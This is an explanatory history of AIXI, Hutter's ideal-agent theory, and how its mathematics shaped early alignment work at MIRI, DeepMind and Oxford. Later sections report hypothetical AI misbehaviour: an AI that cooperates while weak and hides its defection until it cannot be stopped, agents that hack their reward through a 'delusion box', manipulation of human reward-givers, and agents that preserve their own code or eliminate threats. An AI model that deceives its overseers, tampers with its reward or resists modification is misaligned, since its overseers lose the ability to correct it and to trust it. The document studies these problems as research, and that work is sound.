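# How AIXI and the Theory of Ideal Agents Influenced Early AI Alignment Research

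## What AIXI is and what it assumes

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal artificial agent. The agent has unlimited computing power, can learn to predict any environment that a computer could simulate, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, and he, his students and others have since built a body of theory around it called universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI. No computer can carry out the calculation that defines AIXI, so nobody can build it. Researchers use it as a limiting case, an agent specified so completely that they can prove things about it.

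That made it attractive to early researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), who had no capable general-purpose systems to study. Between about 2000 and 2018, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a Californian nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013), the company DeepMind and several universities stated some of the field's first technical problems in terms of AIXI. Researchers still disagree about whether AIXI was a good guide. The theory remains in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but concedes a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

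### The loop of actions and percepts

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent sends out an action, $a_k$, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action for every history it might face. An environment is a rule that fixes the next percept, or the probabilities of the possible percepts, given the history and the latest action.

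Leike's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions are motor commands and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.

So far this is ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Universal AI makes fewer assumptions than most reinforcement learning theory, which assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision. Many of that theory's guarantees also require that the agent can recover from any mistake. An Atari game fits both assumptions fairly well, since the screen shows nearly everything and a lost game restarts. In Hutter's setting, the agent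 may need to remember something from a thousand cycles ago, and it may never recover from one bad move.

Hutter gives a small example of the problem an agent faces when it does not know its environment. In each of two environments, the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The first action must be 0 to reach heaven in one environment and 1 in the other. An agent that does not know which environment it is in cannot be sure of reaching heaven, however clever it is. "Optimal" can therefore mean at most that the agent does best on average over the environments it might be in, and someone has to choose how much weight each environment gets.

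### The Solomonoff prior

Hutter took the weights from Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s had worked out a general theory of prediction. The idea is to write every hypothesis about the world as a program for a universal Turing machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and to give a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. A 3-bit program gets 1/8, a 4-bit program 1/16, and so on, with each extra bit halving the weight. The halving has a natural reading. If one feeds the machine random bits by tossing a coin, $2^{-\ell}$ is the chance that the first $\ell$ tosses spell out that particular program. (The choice of machine fixes how long each program is, and so affects the weights.)

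For a string of data $x$, the Solomonoff prior adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal Turing machine, $p$ is a program, and the asterisk means that anything may follow $x$. Every hypothesis that fits the data keeps some weight, but the short ones get most of it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, illustrates this preference with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everybody answers 10, but the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and the prior quantifies that preference.

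It also provably predicts well. Suppose some program generates the data, and let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program, called the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. At each step, the prior gives some probability to the symbol that actually comes next, and the error is 1 minus that probability. Hutter shows that the sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K$, or about 35 if the shortest program is 100 bits long. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions eventually become almost certain and correct. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random processes whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

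The weights do not sum to exactly 1, because some programs stop producing output partway through. This rarely affects the choice between actions, and one can rescale the weights.

### The rule for choosing an action

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. AIXI also acts, so its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts in reply. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

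$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ for its length. The last sum includes only programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The early part of that sequence is the agent's actual history, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs that would have printed a different history.

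The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the final cycle $m$, when the agent's life ends. To its left, sums alternate with maxima. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, which the agent does not control, and each maximum takes the best action available once that percept has arrived. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, alternating between its own moves and its opponent's. The notation $\arg\max$ means "the action that achieves the maximum", and AIXI takes that action. It then receives a real percept and repeats the calculation. In versions without a fixed final cycle, later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite.

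Recent papers tend to define AIXI more compactly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) combines all the candidate environments into a single "mixture environment", weighted by their priors, and defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward in that mixture. A candidate environment may be random, in which case a surprising percept lowers its weight without necessarily reducing it to zero.

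### A worked example

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. (Real programs would be far longer, and infinitely many would fit.) One cycle remains, and the agent can take action A or action B.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Normalised weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

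The weights 1/8 and 1/32 add up to 5/32, and dividing each by that total gives 0.8 and 0.2. With these rewards the choice is easy: A has an expected reward of 0.8 and B of 0.2. Now make B a better bet, so that it pays 0.5 instead of 0 in the first environment and still pays 1 in the second. The two sums become:

- A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
- B: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

AIXI still picks A, even though only B yields some reward in both environments. The rule has no separate term for caution.

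Now suppose that before the agent acts, it receives an observation that the first program could not have produced. AIXI rules that program out. The second program's raw weight is still 1/32, but it is the only program left, so its normalised weight rises from 0.2 to 1. A is now worth 0 and B is worth 1, so AIXI switches to B.

Adding a second cycle shows how the alternating sums and maxima let the agent's plan account for what it will have learned before it acts again. This example keeps the improved version of B, restores both programs, and has each environment give the same rewards in both cycles. Whichever action the agent takes first, it can tell from the reward which environment it is in and then collect 1 in the last cycle. Starting with A is therefore worth 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 1) = 1.8, and starting with B is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 1) + 0.2 × (1 + 1) = 1.6.

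### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The same weights can grade any agent, not only AIXI. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn each part of it into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent's policy is $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a cap that keeps the sums finite. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. An agent's score is its expected reward summed over all these environments, with simpler environments given more weight. In the last-cycle example above, with the improved B, an agent that picks A would gain 1/8 from the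 two environments together, and one that picks B would gain 3/32, which normalise to the earlier figures of 0.8 and 0.6.

Surprisingly, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low in the resulting rankings, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

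The measure also favors agents that make good bets over agents that are merely lucky. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Answering "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by answering "No", but "Yes" is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows.

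AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure. This is not very surprising, because the measure was developed from an ordering of agents that Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's own equations.

### Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what AIXItl changes

The problem is the sum over programs. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing the next symbol. No general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. One can run more programs for longer, adding each program's weight when it prints the symbol, and the total will rise towards the true value, but there is no general way to know when it is close.

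A quantity is limit computable if some procedure keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, with no known point at which the answer is final. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter found in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that in general it is not, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, so increasingly accurate estimates can keep alternating between them. Second, with an infinite future, the original formula for an action's value assumed that the interaction never ends, which is itself too hard to check. An agent is limit computable if it only has to come within any chosen small margin of the best value and if value is defined step by step. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the least one should ask of an ideal agent, since nothing beyond that level can be approximated on an ordinary computer.

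Hutter had earlier proposed a different solution, a bounded agent called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies rather than candidate environments. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep inflated estimates from deciding the action, a preliminary stage searches all proofs up to a set length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their own expected reward.

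Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well as any other program that has length at most $l$, runs for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. Programs are compared by the expected reward they can justifiably claim. AIXItl is computable, but its computation time per cycle grows as $t\cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 100 bits, the agent must run about $10^{30}$ programs before each action.

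Leike states that AIXItl does not converge to AIXI as its time and length limits grow. He traces the problem to the proof search, which needs axioms that are neither too weak nor too strong. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make a more conditional claim in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that one can show convergence for some kinds of reward, depending on the strength of the proof system. Leike thinks AIXI describes what a very capable agent would do, ignoring the details of how it is built, and that nobody should read it as a blueprint.

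### Four assumptions in the definition

Much of the later argument over AIXI concerns four things that its definition takes for granted.

AIXI is assumed to have unlimited computing power. Leike deliberately sets aside limits on computation to see which problems remain. Chess is no longer a problem, because the agent can search every possible game. But the agent still has to learn how an unknown environment works and decide when to explore and when to settle for what already works.

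The agent is outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. In Hutter's diagram, agent and environment are two machines that write messages to each other, and each calculates on a private tape that the other cannot reach. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also by Wyeth and Hutter, notes that nothing in the environment can therefore overwrite the agent's policy. Leike considers the assumption accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. A robot, by contrast, is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about. The anvil problem is whether an agent like AIXI could understand that a falling anvil would destroy it.

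AIXI receives its reward from outside, as part of the percept that also contains the observation, and nothing else in the equation specifies the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement for its flexibility, since the agent always maximises reward and whoever controls the reward can attach it to any task. Hutter expected that humans would eventually have that control. In their 2025 paper on value, Wyeth and Hutter define a broader family of agents that maximise other functions of the history and need no reward signal.

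AIXI assumes that the true environment is one of its hypotheses. Researchers call this the realisable case, or say that the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the process that generates the agent's experience. Leike considers this a weak assumption because AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, and adds that there is no evidence that the physical universe is incomputable. But AIXI itself is not computable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses.

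## How the theory reached DeepMind, MIRI and the universities

Hutter developed AIXI at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA), near Lugano, Switzerland, where he joined Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in 2000. He described it that year in a report, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), and published it at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2001. On his web page for the paper, Hutter quotes a reviewer who said that the theory, if its claims were true, might inspire AI "for years (decades?)".

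Machine learning researchers were slow to take up AIXI. Legg wrote in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his doctoral thesis under Hutter, that it was still "not widely known in academic circles". Its following came from a community interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Members argued on mailing lists, and a few already worried about what such an AI would do.

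Some people learned the theory and took it into new jobs, and others used its mathematics in their own papers. The theory may also have supplied the terms in which someone first stated a safety problem. This kind of influence is the hardest to check, because someone else may have made the same point earlier in ordinary words.

### The mailing-list debates of 2002 and 2003

Hutter saved some early reactions, without names or dates, in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One writer found the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically" because of AIXItl's exhaustive search. Another thought the exponential computation it requires might turn out small enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon.

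Questions relevant to safety also came up early. In 2002, one critic told Hutter that AIXI would seize control of its own reward, and got no answer. That April, the mailing-list post *decision theory papers* (2002) asked how an agent could evaluate outcomes itself instead of leaving the evaluation to its environment, as AIXI does. The post pointed out that people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. An agent's objectives would therefore have to concern the state of the world as well as the information that reaches the agent.

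In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, used AIXI to make an argument about safety on the AGI mailing list. He was debating Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente and expected to learn how to give an AI good morals by working with one. Yudkowsky thought this approach could fail without warning. He described a programmer who believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because it benefits from doing so, and the programmer takes this as confirmation. Once the AI is far more intelligent than the programmer, it no longer benefits from cooperating, and it hides that fact until nobody can stop it.

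Goertzel could always reply that Novamente would be different, but AIXI is completely defined, so nobody can appeal to features it will acquire later. Yudkowsky valued it as "an acid test of your intuitions" and proposed a trial. If he could show that Goertzel's strategy would wipe out the human species when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not spotted the flaw, Goertzel should accept a "practice loss" and agree not to try to build a superhuman AI yet. Goertzel did not agree to the trial. He wrote that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, that he was typing between more urgent jobs, and that his team understood Novamente far better than he understood AIXI.

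Yudkowsky also claimed that humans could easily solve some physically realisable problems that AIXItl could not. Shane Legg, also on the list, guessed that he had in mind a quiz on Gödel statements, which are true mathematical sentences that a consistent formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky said he did not, and that he expected AIXItl to far outperform humans at such a quiz. Readers later summarised his claim as saying that AIXItl fails in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

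The Singularity Institute's worries about AI seem to predate this exchange about AIXI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his earlier mistakes, Yudkowsky writes that in 2001 he had already noticed the problem of Friendly AI, his name for AI that would remain safe for humanity however intelligent it became. He told Goertzel in 2003 that he had not thought very hard about AIXI either, and that his main conclusions rested on a large body of unpublished theory.

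Yudkowsky could also make his case without AIXI. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, was defending a proposal to train AI to value human happiness, as expressed in faces, voices and body language. In a May 2003 exchange that Hibbard quoted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy that goal too. AIXI gave him a clearer way to demonstrate a danger he already believed in, though it did not persuade Goertzel, at least in their exchange.

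### Legg's thesis and the founding of DeepMind

Legg came to the theory from mathematics. He wrote a master's thesis on Solomonoff induction in New Zealand in the 1990s, worked at Goertzel's startup Webmind, and then spent about four years at IDSIA. Most of *Machine Super Intelligence* is technical. One chapter, on how powerful a computable predictor can be, shows that an algorithm able to predict every sequence below a moderate level of complexity must itself be complex.

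In the last chapter, Legg considered whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that the human brain is unlikely to be the limit of intelligence. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and he put the speed in a microchip wire at 300 million. A brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts. Machines more intelligent than people could design still better machines, a process that I. J. Good had named an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Legg wanted people to prepare even if the probability of this was small, because ethical debate has usually lagged behind technology and good answers would take a long time to find.

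Legg draws on the theory only once here, when he reasons from the informal definition behind the Legg–Hutter measure that a superintelligent machine would have something close to absolute power. None of this depends on a theorem about AIXI.

Legg described the Singularity Institute as perhaps the premier organisation working on the safe development of powerful AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He wrote that the institute listed Hutter's work among its core readings because AIXI was the only comprehensive mathematical theory of machine superintelligence. He added that Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether the theory could help researchers study the safety of intelligent machines. Legg hoped his own introduction to AIXI would encourage others to do the same. His doctoral work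 won him a $10,000 prize from the institute.

Legg disagreed with the institute about method, however. In a blog post written before DeepMind existed, he said the institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only a single coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of being safe. He thought betting everything on one such project would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation, something like a venture capital company for AGI, that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.

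On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. His final slide, recorded in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), predicted that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common. Legg also expected researchers to have strong algorithms for "deep belief networks" (a kind of neural network) and to understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He predicted that many groups would then work on brain-like AGI, and that the most promising would get access to the largest supercomputers, while there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

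Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in the same year, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Only months before the founding, Legg had told a public audience that AGI research was likely to advance faster than the theory needed to make it safe. In an interview in June 2011, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When asked how likely human extinction was within roughly a year of human-level AI, he replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

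In the same interview, Legg was asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, a surprising answer from someone with his training. He thought some theoretical questions were worth considering in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of how AGI would work.

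### Hutter's group and its later jobs

By 2008 Hutter was at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, which became the main centre for the theory. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three others published MC-AIXI, a scaled-down version of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. Legg had already cited it in the Halloween talk as evidence of progress, and Wood noted that its developers were by then teaching it draughts, with chess to follow.

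The table gives the best-known moves between this circle and DeepMind.

| Researcher | Link to universal AI | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctorate under Hutter at IDSIA, 2008 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010 |
| Joel Veness | Co-author of MC-AIXI, 2011 | DeepMind |
| Laurent Orseau | Papers on AIXI and its assumptions from about 2011 | DeepMind |
| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU, 2016 | Oxford briefly, then DeepMind |
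| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU, 2018 | DeepMind |
| Marcus Hutter | Originator of AIXI | DeepMind |

Hutter was the last to move. Lex Fridman introduced him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind in the *Marcus Hutter* episode of his podcast in February 2020, after most of the events in this history.

At DeepMind, the influence is easiest to see in people, but it is also easy to overstate. IDSIA supplied the company with several kinds of researchers. Legg also thanks Alex Graves, Tom Schaul and Daan Wierstra in his acknowledgements, and all three later worked at DeepMind and are best known for research on neural networks. A background in universal AI did not commit anyone to building systems from its equations. David Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper, became famous for AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with search and did not use the Solomonoff prior.

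The theory has a closer link to DeepMind's safety work. In 2017 the company released a set of small grid-based environments for testing whether learning agents behave safely. Four of the project's eight authors, Leike, Everitt, Orseau and Legg, had previously studied ideal agents, though the agents they tested here were ordinary reinforcement learning systems.

### Borrowed mathematics at MIRI, Oxford and elsewhere

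Researchers outside Hutter's circle could also use the theory, and several early examples came from people who liked the framework but wanted to change part of it. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the Legg–Hutter measure is biased unless the choice of universal Turing machine is restricted, then rebuilt the measure with simpler finite-state machines. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) examined when expected utility is well defined for an agent like AIXI whose utility function takes a complete sequence of perceptions as input. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, objected that the Legg–Hutter measure ignores limits of time and space, so an actual agent built to satisfy it would compute forever and never act.

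Some of the most effective criticism of AIXI came from Hutter's own group, which took Hibbard's worry further. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure under a badly chosen universal prior, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under another prior. They also showed that one standard sense in which AIXI is optimal is trivial, because every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments. They concluded that this undermined all the existing optimality results for AIXI.

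The Singularity Institute continued to pay attention to AIXI after 2008. At its 2009 Singularity Summit, one speaker presented AIXI as an upper limit on possible intelligence, one that might be lower than the superintelligence others at the event expected. Coverage of the event in the magazine The New Atlantis was sceptical. Yudkowsky had planned a full critique of AIXI, but readers of the forum LessWrong who looked for it around 2011 could find only the 2003 exchange.

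Detailed critiques followed, including *The Problem with AIXI*, a LessWrong essay that develops Yudkowsky's objections but also calls AIXI "one of the most productive pieces of AI exploratory engineering" of recent years. Three specialists in the theory replied anonymously, and one argued that any learning agent, humans included, may fail to foresee that a falling anvil is dangerous. The institute, by then called MIRI, used AIXI in its research programme as the standard example of what an ideal agent leaves out. Its researchers came from outside Hutter's group but used his formalism to state precisely what they thought was missing, and much of the early formulation of the embedded agent problem came from that effort.

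MIRI also held workshops where its staff met Hutter's students and researchers from Oxford. In 2016 Leike published a paper with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI on the grain of truth problem, which arises when one AIXI agent interacts with another. By then MIRI and Hutter's students were working on the same equations, regardless of their views on AIXI as a guide to real AI.

In Oxford, this work centred on the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher there, published work with Orseau in 2016 on how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. Leike spent about six months at the institute after his doctorate. Daniel Dewey, who also worked there, wrote *Learning What to Value*, a 2011 paper on agents that are uncertain about their own goals. In it, he starts from the reward-maximising agent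 and argues against that design.

Some readers who knew reinforcement learning were unimpressed. In an April 2011 Usenet thread, Welch and Tyler (2011) disputed whether Dewey had given the field enough credit. Welch thought Dewey had ignored it, but admitted that he could think of no way to create intelligence without a potential "wirehead problem", meaning a system's tendency to seize control of its own reward.

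Michael Cohen's work dates from the end of this period and the years after it. He worked with Hutter in Canberra before moving to Oxford, and has spent most of his career on safety in the AIXI setting. The two have continued to collaborate, and *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists a joint report from 2024 on the safety of AI that learns by imitation. Oxford drew both people and mathematics from universal AI, though on a smaller scale than DeepMind.

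### Selection or influence

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, observes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (Wyeth, 2026) that researchers in universal AI generally take the risk of human extinction seriously. He suggests that studying the theory might make people more concerned, or that concerned people might choose to study it. If he had to guess, he would pick the second explanation, but he offers no data and warns that his career gives him an incentive to think well of the theory.

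The Singularity Institute fits his guess well. Yudkowsky was worried before he argued about AIXI, and Hay was already associated with an organisation devoted to the problem. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute similarly recalled that AI risk had drawn him to its work, and said he was more worried about AI than most of his colleagues there.

Hutter and Legg fit it much less well. Legg was studying Solomonoff induction about ten years before he wrote his chapter on risk. Hutter defined AIXI in 2000, and his publication list includes a 2024 talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI". Both men worked on the theory long before they made their main public statements about safety, although that order does not show that one led to the other. Legg's chapter relies mostly on Good's argument and on comparisons between brains and computers, and he was on the mailing list in 2003 while Yudkowsky was pressing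 the case.

Leike and Everitt are the hardest cases. They learned the theory in Canberra and then built careers in safety, but the dates of their degrees and jobs do not show which interest came first. Veness also knows the theory well, yet his recent papers with Hutter are about compression, prediction and planning, so knowing the theory evidently does not turn every researcher towards safety. On the whole, the evidence favours Wyeth's guess for MIRI but does not settle it for DeepMind.

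Even if he is right about motives, the theory could still have shaped which problems people worked on, though the evidence is mixed. Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the humans who reward them, and that AIXI might "directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought AIXI probably wouldn't, since hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. He also insisted that manipulation of the humans was a general problem with "nothing specifically to do with AIXI". A commenter on Wyeth's essay, apparently Cohen, makes a stronger claim for the theory's influence, writing that researchers first conceived of inner misalignment (a trained system pursuing a goal other than the one its training rewarded) within the AIXI framework. The comment cites no paper. The theory's influence is much clearer for embedded agency, since MIRI's researchers arrived at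 many of its puzzles by asking what would happen to AIXI if it were part of the physical world.

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a similar concern by another route. They developed assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and learns about them from what the person does. The approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour that Russell and Andrew Ng had worked on by 2000. In 1995, before AIXI existed, Russell had also proposed a different ideal for AI, called bounded optimality. Orseau and Ring describe its goal as the best program that a particular machine can run within its limits of time and space.

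Researchers therefore did not need Hutter's theory to see the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective. Wyeth thinks assistance games have a weakness similar to the one critics find in AIXI, because they treat the person and the machine as basic objects and don't explain how either is part of the physical world. The two traditions were also connected. Hay, whom Legg had named in 2008 as the student testing AIXI's use for safety, wrote his doctoral thesis under Russell at Berkeley, on how an agent should decide which computations are worth running.

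## The view that ideal agents revealed real safety problems

When an AI system behaves badly, its designers can usually blame its limits, such as having too little data or planning too few steps ahead. AIXI's learning and planning have no such limits, so if it does something its designers would hate, the fault lies in the goal they gave it. People who value the theory see this as its main contribution to safety, because it let them prove that a goal fails, where earlier writers could only describe informally how it might fail. Wyeth adds in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that AIXI pursues an explicit reward and nothing else, which makes it very hard to fool oneself into thinking it is friendly.

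Most of the results date from 2011 to 2020 and use the same method. The researcher starts with an agent like AIXI, changes its goal or relaxes one assumption about its world, and works out what the best possible agent would then do. The goal is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each history of actions and percepts. AIXI's reward is a special case.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal agent would do if it could control its own inputs. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. In each cycle, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs that program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent sees only the result. At the start, the program changes nothing. The box represents any real way for an agent to control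 its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

They compared four agents that learn and plan in the same way and differ only in what they value and when.

| Agent | What it maximises | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward in its percepts | Yes | It can set the reward to 1 in every cycle |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Yes | It can show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
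| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can make its observations trivially predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Hypotheses eliminated by some distant date | Not consistently | Observations that it wrote itself eliminate nothing |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, which includes AIXI, the argument takes two lines. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 1$. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)\times 1$, an estimate that generously assumes the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

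$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The goal-seeking agent has a much lower threshold for faking success. Its utility halves with every cycle of delay, so a faked success after 3 observations beats a real one after 10 steps when $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128.

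Neither calculation depends on how the agent makes its predictions. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any prior over histories, not only AIXI's. A better predictor would become sure of the box sooner. Hibbard also notes that the arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs.

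In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview for MIRI, Orseau explained why the knowledge-seeking agent avoids self-delusion. An agent can fake a reward but cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant in its own inputs. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property, but he wasn't certain. He also acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In a random environment, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which is arguably another kind of self-delusion. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were then finishing a paper on a version for random environments without this defect. Even so, an agent that seeks only knowledge is hard to use for anything except science.

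### Mortality and self-preservation

In the delusion box experiment nothing can damage the agent, so it can deceive itself without risk. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), removed part of that protection by letting the agent rewrite its own code and letting the environment read that code but not change it. The paper posed the Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent very high reward for turning itself into a "simpleton" that can only repeat some default action. In the usual analysis, given in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser accepts because doing so yields more reward than any alternative. If the agent has misread the situation, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to recover.

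In the delusion box paper, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 in each cycle in which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, only two programs are possible, the original and a simpleton that makes the delusion box output a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent makes the box output 1 for as long as its original code runs. Its reward therefore always equals the survival agent's utility, so the two optimal agents behave identically, although nobody gave the reinforcement learner the goal of preserving its code.

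This was a formal counterpart to Steve Omohundro's plain-language argument from 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems of almost any kind will tend to protect themselves and their goals. The formal version covers only an agent that already knows its environment and still receives true information alongside the false reward. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect a learning agent to behave the same way. They were less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which must blind itself to use the box. They suggested that it might first look for a safe state in which to do so, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

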